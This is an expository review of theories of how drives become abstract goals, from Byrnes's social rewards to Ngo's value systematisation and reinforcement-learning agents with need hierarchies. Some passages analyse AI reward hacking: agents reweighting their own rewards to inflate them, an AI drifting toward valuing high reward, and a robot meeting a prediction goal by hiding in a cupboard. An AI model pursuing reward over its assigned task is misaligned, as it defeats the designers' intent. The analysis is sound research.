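Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why people care about one another. He proposes that inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that indicates someone else is present. A short-term predictor learns to switch on this signal when a person is only thinking of somebody. The signal briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. If the cortex produces a feeling at that moment, the Steering Subsystem can treat it as the other person's feeling and deliver a reward or a penalty in response.

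The reward depends on two further quantities, how important the other person seems and whether they count as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes's description amounts roughly to

reward = importance × stance × the other person's feeling

where stance is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend feels pleasure of 4 and the importance is 0.5, the reward is 2. If an enemy feels the same pleasure, it is −2. Byrnes then separates the cases in which the other person is thinking about you from those in which they are not.

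| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone you admire | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Approval reward may be the most useful part of the theory for explaining abstract values, because it doesn't specify what other people approve of. It can reward wearing baggy jeans among teenagers who admire them, or telling the truth among people who admire honesty. Byrnes thinks imagining other people's approval brings a little of the same reward, and that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. Somebody who grew up among honest people might therefore feel proud of telling the truth even when no one could find out. One reader objected that this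 explains why people follow a norm, but not why anyone first punished others for breaking it. Byrnes answered that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, so others learn to read anger as a sign of what a person cares about. Showing anger at dishonesty then becomes a way to impress people who value honesty.

A person can end up wanting something quite different from what a drive rewards. Sympathy reward, for example, makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer, but a person can end the unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, by persuading himself that the friend is fine, or by coming to see her as unimportant or as an enemy. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people keep paying attention than why they stop, and suggests that approval is part of the answer, since people admire compassion.

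In his 2024 sketch of this theory, Byrnes calls the division of the brain and the short-term predictors solid, but describes the social circuits as speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has found the neurons that would mark another person as a friend or an enemy.

### Evidence from types of brain cell

Differences in cell variety across the brain offer some independent support for Byrnes's division. For genes to wire neighbouring groups of neurons differently, the groups generally need a chemical difference that growing nerve fibres can detect. A region full of specific inborn circuits should therefore contain many types of neuron, while a region that learns from scratch could repeat a few types many times. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the adult human brain based on gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei. They found especially diverse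 neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which together contain the brainstem.

Hunger is an example of a drive made up of distinct types of cell. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry, a nearby group is active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes guesses that the neurons for friends and enemies work the same way.

But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes, which could require many cell types without adding any source of reward. The count also doesn't show whether the inborn rewards include anything social, or whether a concern for fairness depends on them.

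### How much has to be inborn

Pope and Turner called the inborn reward circuitry "crude", a word Byrnes would not use. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while listing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions. Both sides therefore think people learn nearly all of their particular desires. They disagree about how much must be built into the rewards for those desires to include a lasting concern for other people.

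Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. He thinks it follows from how brains learn to predict reward, because another person's injury resembles one's own and so seems bad too. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. For example, someone can love feta and dislike tofu, though they look similar. A person who at first winced at a stranger's injury would learn that the injury didn't hurt him, just as the brain in the earlier example learned to ignore unseen spiders.

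The simulated agents that shared food fit Byrnes's view, since seeing a partner starve made no difference until Yoshida and Man added the partner's need to the agent's own drive. But those partners could not return a favour, and people usually can. One of Byrnes's critics argued that being nice earns good reactions almost everywhere, so someone who moves from a small religious town to a big city may stop quoting the Bible but will stay nice. This explains why kindness lasts, but it makes kindness a means to good reactions, so such a person should stop being kind once he is sure that it will bring him nothing.

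Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them but aren't moved by them. If intelligence and an ordinary upbringing were enough to make people care about justice, such people would be hard to explain. But he relies partly on sociopaths he has known, and shard theory could explain them as people for whom a friend's smile is less rewarding. Sociopaths are evidence that inborn differences matter, but not that the inborn circuitry has to be complicated.

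The two theories also differ over what makes a value last. Byrnes holds that unless the brain stops updating a desire, it lasts only while it matches a real pattern in the rewards, so people who keep caring about their friends must normally have drives that keep rewarding it. In shard theory, an established value can help to preserve itself by steering the person away from experiences that would strengthen competing values, so simple rewards early in life might be enough to make it last. The office robot's interest in maps could then outlast its need for docks, if the robot could foresee what would weaken that interest. On Byrnes's account, the interest would normally fade once the robot no longer needed docks, as it would in a textbook learner.

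## How concrete goals could become abstract ones

Even if the office robot comes to value mapping for its own sake, this new goal may still be concrete. Few theories address how a concrete goal could become abstract, because computational accounts of learning and decision-making often take goals as given (Molinaro, 2023).

Three proposals address how concrete goals could become abstract. Rigoli suggests that people work out what their concrete ends have in common. The psychologist Mark Muraven suggests that broader goals settle conflicts between simple needs. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that agents come to treat many values as cases of a simpler one.

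Describing a goal more abstractly doesn't create a new goal. A robot driving down a corridor is also mapping the third floor and learning about the building, and a person can switch between such descriptions at will. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* discusses theories in which people shift between concrete and abstract descriptions to suit their circumstances. On these theories, an abstract description makes people more consistent and less distractible, but also less responsive to changes around them and less sure what to do next. That suggests why abstract goals might be useful. But someone who starts to call her morning run "staying healthy" may have changed only the words. If health has become her goal, we would expect her to stop running when a doctor tells her it is damaging her heart.

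### Working out what several goals share

Rigoli's example is a person who has won approval by attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. Through conditioned reinforcement, the person comes to value each custom for its own sake. Their brain then extracts what the customs have in common, "respecting tradition". The person comes to value respecting tradition too, and pursues it in situations where they have never been rewarded, such as planning a wedding. Rigoli acknowledges that this explanation is still untested speculation.

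The difficult step is going from noticing what the customs have in common to caring about it. An anthropologist could notice that all three customs are traditional without wanting to respect tradition. Rigoli himself argues that learning what leads to what doesn't change the brain's table of what is desirable. Noticing what several customs share also only adds knowledge, so some further process seems necessary to make the shared feature desirable.

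A simple learning rule could provide one, although Rigoli gives no formula. Suppose each custom activates two signals in the brain, one specific to that custom and one for "traditional", which all three share. The value of a custom is the sum of the weights on its active signals. After each experience, the brain corrects those weights by part of the prediction error, as in the example of the spider and the song. If every custom brings approval worth 1, the weight of the shared signal settles at 0.75 and that of each specific signal at 0.25, because the brain corrects the shared weight on all three customs. A wedding custom that the person has never practised also activates the shared signal, so it starts with a value of 0.75. Its starting value would be 0.5 if the person had learned only one custom, and 0.9 if they had learned nine.

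This rule needs no separate inference, but it works only if the brain already has a signal for "traditional". The 0.75 is still a prediction of approval, so it would fall if the new custom brought none. Respecting tradition would become a goal in its own right only if the brain treated the prediction itself as a reward.

The robot receives no approval, so its concrete goals must have grown out of charge or comfort. It might have learned to value charting empty rooms, correcting its map when a wall moves, and recording when the docks are busy. All three add to its knowledge of the building. If it has a signal for that knowledge, the signal will gain most of the weight, and the robot should also value noting which doors lock at night. This would be weak evidence of an abstract goal, because noting a locked door is a lot like noting a busy dock. A better test is whether the robot values downloading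 the accurate floor plan described earlier, because downloading it is unlike the three activities but also adds to the robot's knowledge of the building.

### Settling a conflict between needs

Muraven's Goal Dynamics model (2025) starts with an infant who has a few simple needs. She needs to be close to a caregiver, and she probably also needs to explore, to feel competent and to have some control over what happens. These are more than primal drives, but she can satisfy each of them in a concrete and immediate way. New goals then develop as follows:

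1. Each need is satisfied only for a while. In her father's arms the infant feels secure, but her wish to explore grows. On the floor she can explore, but soon she wants to be held.
2. She can act on only one need at a time, so the needs conflict.
3. Switching between them brings no lasting relief, because the neglected need keeps building up. Muraven compares this to a livelock, in which computer processes stay busy without making progress.
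4. She tries other behaviour, at random, by copying people or by following instruction. Her father's smile has often come with being held, and she finds that seeing it from across the room is reassuring. She can now explore while she watches his face.
5. Because the smile eases the conflict, looking for it becomes a goal of its own. Attempted solutions that make matters worse tend to disappear.

The new goals also conflict, and the process repeats. Over the years the child goes from seeking smiles to seeking spoken praise, good marks and social acceptance.

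Muraven supports the model with findings about infants, but he reported no simulation when he outlined it for AI researchers, who he hoped would build agents based on it. A simulation in *Simulating Infant's Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) is relevant to his claim that switching fails. It placed an artificial infant on a line of ten cells with a caregiver at one end. Exploring gave a reward of 0.1 per step in the cell next to the caregiver and 0.9 in the farthest cell. The chance of becoming upset also rose with distance, to 9 per cent per step, and each step away from the caregiver while upset carried a penalty of 0.3. An upset infant that returned to a reliable caregiver received a reward of 1 and became happy again.

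This infant learned to travel back and forth between the caregiver and a point six cells away, and collected about 150 in every 500 steps. An infant whose caregiver always punished it stayed eight cells away, was upset most of the time and collected almost nothing. So switching can be a stable and fairly effective way to handle two needs. The self-regulating agents described earlier, which walked to whichever resource they were short of, also did well by switching.

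The result doesn't refute Muraven, because the simulated infant had no way to get comfort from a distance and its rewards were fixed, so it could not have found a substitute for contact or acquired a new goal. Zhou and colleagues also describe their results as preliminary. Their infant with an unreliable caregiver behaved much like the one with a reliable caregiver, whereas attachment theory predicts that it would cling. The simulation shows that conflict between needs won't always force an agent to look for something better than alternating between them.

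Even when an agent finds something better, it may still be only a means to an end. A smile that lets the infant both feel safe and explore is worth more than one that only makes her feel safe, so an ordinary learner would seek it. A smile is also concrete. Praise and good marks are closer to an abstract goal, but the child has to learn what counts as praise, and conflict alone doesn't explain how she forms that concept.

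Suppose every dock the office robot knows of is in a hot room. The robot charges, overheats, leaves to cool down and runs low on charge again. If it then finds a dock beside an open window, the conflict between its two drives ends, and it only has to remember where that dock is. The conflict would push it towards a broader goal only if no single dock stayed suitable for long, perhaps because the sun moves round the building and cleaners keep unplugging the docks. Knowing the building would then serve both drives better than relying on any one dock.

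Muraven's model does not clearly predict what happens next if the robot gets a permanent battery and the whole building stays cool. Mapping would then no longer ease any conflict. The robot should keep mapping if mapping has become a goal in its own right, but it should gradually stop if agents drop solutions that no longer work.

### Treating many values as one

Ngo defines value systematisation as learning to represent earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to progress in science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. Less drastic examples include a person who turns several worries about damage to nature into an identity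 as an environmentalist, and a child whose desire to win games grows into a desire for large achievements.

The office robot could go through the same process. It begins with separate values for charting rooms, correcting walls and tracking docks. One evening it has time either to chart a new storeroom or to check a wall that may have moved, and its values don't determine which matters more. It then finds a simpler value, knowing the building, that covers all three. This settles the choice, because the robot should now do whatever fills the largest gap in its knowledge. Finally, it judges its old values by the new one. Though it once valued charting every room, it may stop charting storerooms that are all alike, because it would learn almost nothing from another one.

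This last step can overturn an old value completely. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for itself, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever that is useful. He thinks a settlement among shards could leave some of them with almost no power, and that discussions of shard theory tend to overlook this possibility.

How far the process goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. He gives no formula, but a rough one makes the trade-off easier to see:

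score = complexity + λ × (earlier judgements overturned)

The agent prefers the lowest score, and λ sets how conservative the agent is. The complexities and overturned judgements below are invented for a robot that has made ten judgements so far.

| Candidate | Complexity | Judgements overturned | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate values | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
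| Knowing the building | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Knowing everything | 1 | 6 | 1.3 | 4 | 19 |
| No values at all | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 |

A very conservative robot keeps its three values, and a moderately conservative one adopts the broader value. With λ near zero, the robot stops caring about anything, because, as one of Ngo's readers pointed out, having no values is simplest. Systematisation therefore requires a preference for simplicity that is neither too weak nor too strong. The right strength may differ between subjects, since people often systematise their morals but rarely their taste in food. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more.

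He also describes the opposite process, value concretisation. An AI that values acquiring resources might be trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Valuing money would then earn just as much reward, and if that value were simpler, the broader one could disappear. The robot could likewise go from valuing knowledge of the building to valuing knowledge of its docks.

Several readers asked why an agent would make the switch. Suppose you love two friends and discover that a healthy economy would help them both. You might work to improve the economy, but only as a means to their welfare, and you would have no reason to start loving the economy instead. Ngo replied that this argument holds only when the original values are clear. A person with rules against lying and against causing harm still has to decide what counts as a lie and which rule takes priority when they conflict,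 and the rules as they stand don't settle many of these cases.

But people can settle conflicts between intuitions without forming anything more abstract. Another reader pointed out that they often follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time. They can also add an exception for each conflict, like expert chess players, whose rules of thumb become more detailed and qualified with experience. Ngo's argument works better for agents that must act in a very wide range of new situations, because even a long list of exceptions soon fails to cover them.

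Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative. The closest he comes to evidence from machines is grokking, in which a neural network that already fits its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases after further training. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions that generalise. But grokking involves questions with right answers, so researchers can test a simpler rule on new cases. When the robot decides to skip the storerooms, there is no right answer to show whether it has understood its old values better or abandoned one of them.

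### How to tell the proposals apart

The proposals differ most clearly in what triggers abstraction. Rigoli's trigger is having several ends with something in common, Muraven's is conflict between needs, and Ngo's is a preference for simpler values, which matters most when the old values give no clear answer. An experimenter could vary these conditions separately in groups of robots that can all acquire new ends.

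| Change in training | Shared features (Rigoli) | Conflict (Muraven) | Simplicity (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ends that share a feature, never in competition | More abstraction | No change | Some, if one broad value is simpler |
| Ends that share nothing but compete for time | None | A goal that partly serves both | Only if a simpler value covers both |
| The same ends in a smaller network | No clear prediction | No change | More abstraction |

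After training, the permanent-battery test would show which robots had acquired a new end, and the floor plan would show whether that end was knowing the building or only mapping it.

The proposals also disagree about what happens to the old goals. In Muraven's model, the infant's first needs stay active throughout life, and the newer goals reduce the conflict between them without ending it. Rigoli gives no reason why someone who respects tradition should stop enjoying religious services. Only Ngo expects old ends to turn into means, and one of his readers doubted that. The reader thought that someone who adopts a simple moral rule keeps their old values and feels bad when following the rule means acting against them. If so, a utilitarian should still feel guilty about a useful lie. But the guilt might also be a habit left over from an earlier value, so it wouldn't show that the person still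 holds that value.

Goals at every level may also exist side by side. In the theory of active inference, the brain acts to make its sensations match its expectations, including expectations about the state of the body. According to *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, a person's wish to go to a fancy restaurant is linked to the drive to eat but can lead them to look for restaurants when they aren't hungry. The drive and the more elaborate goal both persist, and each can influence behaviour. The example isn't decisive, because a person who isn't hungry may look for a restaurant out of a desire for company. One reader used a similar theory to argue against Ngo that brains constantly adjust goals at all levels, with no special process of systematisation. Ngo answered that some people systematise far more than others of similar intelligence, which constant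 adjustment in everyone doesn't explain.

The outcome is hard to predict under any of the proposals. Muraven calls the development of goals chaotic, though he thinks teaching and surroundings can guide it. For example, one child may find that reading keeps her near her parents while she explores, and another may win approval through sport. Ngo thinks systematisation is hard to predict or even to detect. The outcome might be easiest to predict in Rigoli's version, because someone who knew all of a person's concrete ends could look for what they shared, although those ends would usually have more than one thing in common.

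### Many abstractions fit the same goals

Attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to one's parents are all ways of respecting tradition. If the parents are devout, all three are also ways of obeying them. In the learning rule above, a signal for "my parents want this" would be active as often as the signal for "traditional", so the two would share the weight equally. Each would end up with about 0.43, and each custom's own signal with about 0.14. A wedding custom that the parents liked would start with a value of 0.86, and one they disliked with 0.43. The person would seem to respect tradition until a traditional custom conflicted with their parents' wishes.

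Muraven's model has the same gap. Reading and sport both ease the conflict between closeness and exploration, and many other pursuits might too. Trial and error can rule out a pursuit that makes the conflict worse, but it can't choose between two that ease it equally well. Muraven accepts that many pursuits could work and uses this to explain why people differ.

Ngo's account of systematisation doesn't determine which values an AI would combine, as his own examples show. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what humans would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value high reward. An AI could easily start with all four values, and so could arrive at any of these three goals.

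The robot's charting, correcting and recording fit the goal of knowing the building. They also fit the goals of having no blanks on the display, keeping records up to date, and being able to predict what its sensors will show. A robot with the last of these goals could satisfy it by staying in a dark, closed cupboard.

More experience rules out some of the candidates. If the parents disapprove of a traditional wedding and the neighbours applaud it, for example, following tradition no longer means obeying the parents. But one candidate fits every rewarded case. "Whatever earns approval" describes all the customs that earned approval, and "whatever leads to charge or comfort" describes everything the robot learned to do for those reasons. Learning from reward can never rule out this candidate, and an agent that settled on it would have returned to its original drive.

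Something besides reward must therefore favour one abstraction over the others. The obvious candidate is simplicity, though what is simple depends on the concepts an agent already has. Ngo accepts this, remarking that it would be strange to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. People get many of their concepts from one another. A child who hears adults praise tradition by name learns a concept that they can then come to value. This may explain why children in the same community often settle on the same abstraction, but it doesn't explain how the first people to value tradition settled on it.

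The robot's concepts would depend on its sensors, its network and its experience of the building. If its designers gave it a camera and a long memory, it might form a concept of the building as a whole. With only a thermometer and a charge meter, it might never form concepts of anything but warm places and places to charge. The designers could therefore influence which abstract goal it adopted, perhaps unintentionally, without putting any term for maps in its reward function.

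## Artificial agents given a hierarchy of needs

Engineers have ranked the needs of robots for decades. In behaviour-based robotics, a controller consists of layers of simple behaviours that run at the same time, such as avoiding obstacles, recharging and wandering. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, explains that most of these robots follow a fixed order of priority, with collision avoidance and charging first. The lower layers work without information about the higher ones, so an engineer can add a layer for exploring without changing those beneath it. The layers resemble Maslow's pyramid, but an engineer chose each one and its place. According to Yang, getting robots to establish their own hierarchies of goals as they keep learning is an open problem.

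### A second network that hands out rewards

Moyo (2024) claims to have made progress on that problem in a short paper, *Creating Hierarchical Dispositions of Needs in an Agent*. The paper starts from the idea that people begin with a simple reward for avoiding pain and seeking pleasure, then build layers of dispositions, each serving the layers below it. If artificial agents could do the same, a designer would only have to write the simple reward, and the agent would develop complex goals by itself.

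Moyo's design adds a second network to an ordinary reinforcement learner. Both networks receive the same information about the current state, but the second one produces signals instead of actions. With a single signal r₁ and a task reward R, the learner trains on

r = R·r₁ + R

For three levels, Moyo expands the formula into one that simplifies to

r = R(1 + r₁(1 + r₂(1 + r₃)))

The multiplication is meant to stop the learner from pursuing a signal while neglecting the task. Suppose the office robot's task reward is its charge, from 0 to 1, and r₁ is 1 when it is mapping and 0 otherwise. With a flat battery, r is 0 whether the robot maps or not. At half charge, mapping raises r from 0.5 to 1, and at full charge it raises r from 1 to 2. This resembles prepotency, because the signal adds more to r as the robot's basic need is better satisfied.

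Moyo tested the three-level version on Pendulum, a standard exercise in which an agent applies a turning force to a hanging rod to balance it upright. Moyo trained five agents from different random starting points and evaluated each over 100 episodes. They learned faster and more steadily than agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and reached higher rewards. In a separate run, Moyo added the formula to an existing agent that had held the best published score. The mean score rose from −155 to −125, and the standard deviation fell from 32 to 18. The comparison used only one run of each version, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

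The formula works differently on Pendulum than for the office robot because R is never above zero. At every step, the agent receives a penalty for being away from upright, moving fast and using force. Raising r₁ by one unit still adds R to the final reward, so when R is negative, a higher signal lowers the reward.

| Task reward R | r when r₁ = 1 | r when r₁ = 0 | r when r₁ = −1 | r when r₁ = −2 |
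|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 |

In the last column, the task is reversed. A state worth −5 gives a reward of +5, while a better state worth −1 gives only +1, so the agent would do best by keeping the rod away from upright. The second network's linear outputs are unbounded, so the architecture doesn't keep r₁ above −1. Moyo's agents did learn to balance the rod, so this reversal presumably didn't happen often, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

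Even without a reversal, the signals can change which states the agent prefers. For example, a state with a task reward of −1 and a signal of 3 yields −4, while a state with a task reward of −3 and a signal of 0 yields −3. The agent therefore prefers the second state, although its task reward is lower. A signal that is the same everywhere only rescales the reward. A constant r₁ of 1, for instance, doubles every penalty and leaves the best policy unchanged. Larger rewards can still alter how fast a network learns, so Moyo's improvement may have come from the change of scale. Multiplying R by a fixed number would have tested this, but Moyo reports no such comparison.

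On Pendulum the formula also reverses Maslow's order, in which higher needs matter least when the agent is doing badly. That is when the signals affect the reward most. They hardly affect it when the rod is balanced and still, because R is then close to zero.

More importantly for the claim about complex goals, Moyo doesn't show that the three signals correspond to needs. The paper doesn't report which situations made r₁, r₂ or r₃ high, or whether r₃ tracked anything more abstract than r₁. Pendulum is a poor test for such a difference because the task has only one goal. The order of the levels comes from where Moyo placed them in the formula, and what they represent is unknown.

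Whether such a robot would pass the permanent-battery test depends on how its designer defines R. If R is the fall in the robot's drive, a battery that never drains keeps R at zero, and the robot gets no reward for mapping, whatever the signals are. If R is the level of charge, it stays at 1 and the robot gets a reward of 1 + r₁. The robot would then keep mapping if the second network had come to reward mapping and had stopped revising its signals. That would be a real case of an acquired end, but Moyo's experiment doesn't show that the second network would ever learn such a signal. In the only sentence on that network's training, Moyo writes that "the critic" learns only from R, without making clear whether "the critic" is the second network or the part of the ordinary learner that estimates values.

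### Needs whose weights the agent can change

In *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, Yang (2023) gives a robot five levels of needs modelled on Maslow's hierarchy. Safety needs come first and include detecting collisions and faults. Next are basic needs, such as energy and communication, and then capability needs, such as working parts and computing power. Above these are teaming needs, which concern the robot's contribution to its group, and learning needs, which concern new skills for the task.

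Yang calculates each level as an expected value. For safety, the formula is

N(safety) = Σ Sᵢ × P(Sᵢ | X, T)

where Sᵢ is the usefulness of one safety feature and P is its probability given the robot's situation X and its task T. If collision detection is worth 10 with a probability of 0.9, and fault detection is worth 5 with a probability of 0.8, the total is 9 + 4 = 13. Each higher level has a similar formula, except that its probabilities also depend on the level below.

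That dependence allows a robot's chance of having enough energy to vary with how safe it is, but it doesn't require the robot to secure its safety first. Yang states that requirement in words instead. The paper also doesn't test this hierarchy of needs. Its main technical proposal is an algorithm for a hierarchy of movements, which has little to do with the robot's needs. The algorithm divides a robot's movements into several linked policies, with simulated hopping, walking and humanoid robots as examples.

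A later system lets the agent learn how much each need matters. In Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, the reward at each step is

R = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃ + n₄u₄

where each u is the utility that the agent has just received for one need and each n is the weight on that need. Yang tested two versions in VIZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. The four utilities were health, ammunition, rewards from the game (such as those for staying alive) and enemies killed. Yang grouped them into low-level safety and basic needs, medium-level recognition needs and high-level achievement needs. Every weight started at 0.25. Standard learning algorithms kept those weights, while Yang's agents could change them.

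In three of the four scenarios, one of Yang's two versions moved nearly all the weight to killing enemies, and the weights on health, ammunition and game rewards shrank to about zero. In the fourth, where the agent had to run down a corridor past monsters to reach a green vest, the final weights were about 0.6 for the vest and 0.4 for killing. Yang compares the agent in the first three scenarios to a brave human hero and the agent in the corridor to a military spy.

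A more mundane explanation is that an agent able to choose the weights on its own rewards has a reason to favour whichever is highest. Suppose one step brings −2 for lost health, −1 for spent ammunition, +1 for staying alive and +3 for a kill. With equal weights the reward is −0.5 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 0.25. With all the weight on kills it is 3. The agent has multiplied its reward by 12 without playing any better, much as a person who could put no weight on hunger would stop minding it without eating.

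This also makes it hard to interpret Yang's finding that the new agents usually achieved higher average scores than the standard algorithms. If those scores are the weighted rewards, some of the advantage could come from the weights. Measuring kills or survival time separately would show whether it does.

The experiment shows priorities changing through learning, but in the opposite direction from Maslow's. The lowest needs lost their weight, and what Yang classed as achievement took over. Health may still have mattered as a means, as charge did for Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, because the agent had to stay alive to kill. No new need appeared, since the agent could only move weight among the four that Yang had listed. The shift in weights also depended on the algorithm, as Yang's other version kept its weights near their starting values in two of the same scenarios.

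### Strict orders and thresholds

A designer who doesn't want the agent to give up its basic needs can fix the order of priority instead. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent has several separate rewards, which the designer can rank in a strict, or lexicographic, order. The agent then considers its second objective only when two plans are exactly equal on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

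Suppose the office robot has charge as its first objective and mapping as its second, and has to choose a plan for the evening.

| Plan | Charge at the end | Rooms mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the dock | 100% | 0 |
| Map the nearby corridor | 97% | 6 |
| Map the north wing | 70% | 20 |
| Map the annexe | 15% | 30 |

Under a strict order, the robot stays on the dock every evening, because driving always uses some charge. It would stay even if it could map the whole building and return at 99.9 per cent. The mapping goal never affects what the robot does, because that goal could only break ties, and quantities such as charge are hardly ever exactly equal.

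A thresholded order avoids this by treating all plans above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the first three plans tie on charge and the robot maps the north wing. With a threshold of 10 per cent, all four tie and it maps the annexe. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the order. If no plan reaches the threshold, the robot takes the one that leaves the most charge.

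If the two objectives are added together instead, the best choice depends on how much each room is worth. If each room is worth one percentage point of charge, mapping the corridor scores highest, with 103 points. If each room is worth 10 points, the annexe scores highest, with 315, although the robot comes back with a nearly flat battery. Unlike a threshold, a sum lets enough success at one objective make up for any failure at another. The curved drive functions described earlier are a compromise between the two.

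With a single threshold, a robot that goes to the dock at 59 per cent charge and leaves at 60 will keep driving back and forth. The usual remedy is to make it charge to a second, higher threshold before leaving, but this can take a long time if the dock is slow.

The strict robot also shows how easy it is to misread the permanent-battery test. With the new battery, all four plans tie at 100 per cent charge, so the robot, which had never mapped before, sets off to map the annexe. To an observer, this would look like a higher need emerging, but the designer had listed mapping as an objective from the start.

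### When a lower need takes all the time

Lehman built a small simulated world, called Maslow's gridworld, in which an agent that puts its lower needs first can leave the higher ones unmet. The agent moves around a grid whose cells satisfy five needs, from shelter up to self-actualisation. Its satisfaction of each need falls at a fixed rate. The agent works on the lowest need that is below its threshold, and stays on a suitable cell until that need is fully met or a lower one becomes urgent. It remembers where it has found useful cells, but its rule for choosing among needs never changes.

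Each cell has a salience, which is how attractive it is to the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how fast it satisfies a need. In the supportive version of the world, the more attractive cells also satisfy needs faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added cells for belonging that were highly attractive but satisfied that need slowly. They stand for products such as a social media feed that soothes a lonely person without giving them company. The agent preferred these cells, spent longer on them and met fewer of its needs on average. The effect grew as Lehman lowered the cells' replenishment rate.

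A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each need falls by 1 unit per step when the agent neglects it and rises by 4 when the agent attends to it. Keeping a need steady then takes one step in five, so the agent has just enough time for all five needs. Now suppose the cells for belonging raise that need by only 1 unit per step. Belonging then takes half the agent's time and the two needs below it still take 40 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for esteem and self-actualisation, which together require 40 per cent. If the cells raise belonging by only half a unit, the lowest three needs require more time than the agent has, and it never gets to the top two.

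The order of priority is only partly responsible, because the agent also chose its cells badly. An agent that learned how well each cell worked would avoid weak ones when it had a better choice. But if every source of belonging were weak, learning wouldn't help, and an agent that followed the order would still neglect the needs above belonging. The office robot could have the same problem in a building where all the docks were slow.

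In a second experiment, Lehman let an optimisation process change the number, attractiveness and strength of the belonging cells. When the process optimised for the agent's engagement, the agent met more needs at first and then fewer, as the world filled with attractive but weak cells. When it optimised for the number of needs met, the cells became both attractive and strong. Lehman was concerned about recommendation systems that compete for people's attention, and he used Maslow's hierarchy as a simple model of those people. He doesn't claim that the hierarchy is true, and the simulation can't support it, because he built the hierarchy into the agent.

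### Language models with needs in their prompts

More recent agents use large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, built simulated city dwellers with a motivation module based on Maslow. Bodily needs such as hunger and fatigue follow a simple rule:

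new need = old need + natural increase − amount satisfied by the last action

with a maximum that the need cannot exceed. If hunger is at 0.6, rises by 0.1 and a meal takes away 0.5, the new value is 0.2.

For safety and social needs, the language model itself estimates the change from a description of the person, their recent experiences and what has just happened. In one of the researchers' examples, a social rejection raises the person's need for company. The model then proposes actions to meet the current need and scores each one for how much the person would like it, whether others would approve and how easy it would be. In the researchers' example of a hungry person, cooking at home scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and ordering a delivery scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the three scores count equally, cooking has the higher average, at 0.8 compared with 0.67.

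Yan and colleagues compared the simulated people's movements with a week of records from 159 people in Beijing. They then removed the motivation module and ran the comparison again. The table also includes Act2Loc, an earlier method for generating realistic travel records.

| Error against the real data | Full agent | Without the motivation module | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely people travel | 0.023 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
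| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.433 | 0.042 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.131 |
| Sequence of intentions | 0.094 | 0.392 | 0.391 |

The module clearly improved the imitation, though for travel the full agent was only slightly better than Act2Loc. It is much less clear that Maslow's hierarchy made the difference, since neither rule for updating needs puts hunger ahead of company. Removing the module also removed the steady rise of hunger and fatigue. People eat and sleep at fairly regular hours, so almost any daily rhythm might have helped. A fairer test would keep all the needs but shuffle their order, or replace the hierarchy with an unranked list.

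The same need can also lead these agents to act differently. In another experiment, using data from New York, Yan and colleagues kept social needs the same but removed the module that chooses between actions. Visits to other people rose from 12.3 to 23.3 per cent of all trips, as agents travelled to see people when a message would have been enough. In the real data, the figure was 15.4 per cent.

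The permanent-battery test is also weaker for these agents. Suppose the researchers fixed an agent's hunger at zero and it still went out for lunch every day. In an animal, that might suggest that lunch had become an end in itself. But a language model has been trained on text about many people who go out for lunch whether they are hungry or not, and it could be imitating them. Its behaviour would then reflect human habits and be little evidence of how a means becomes an end.

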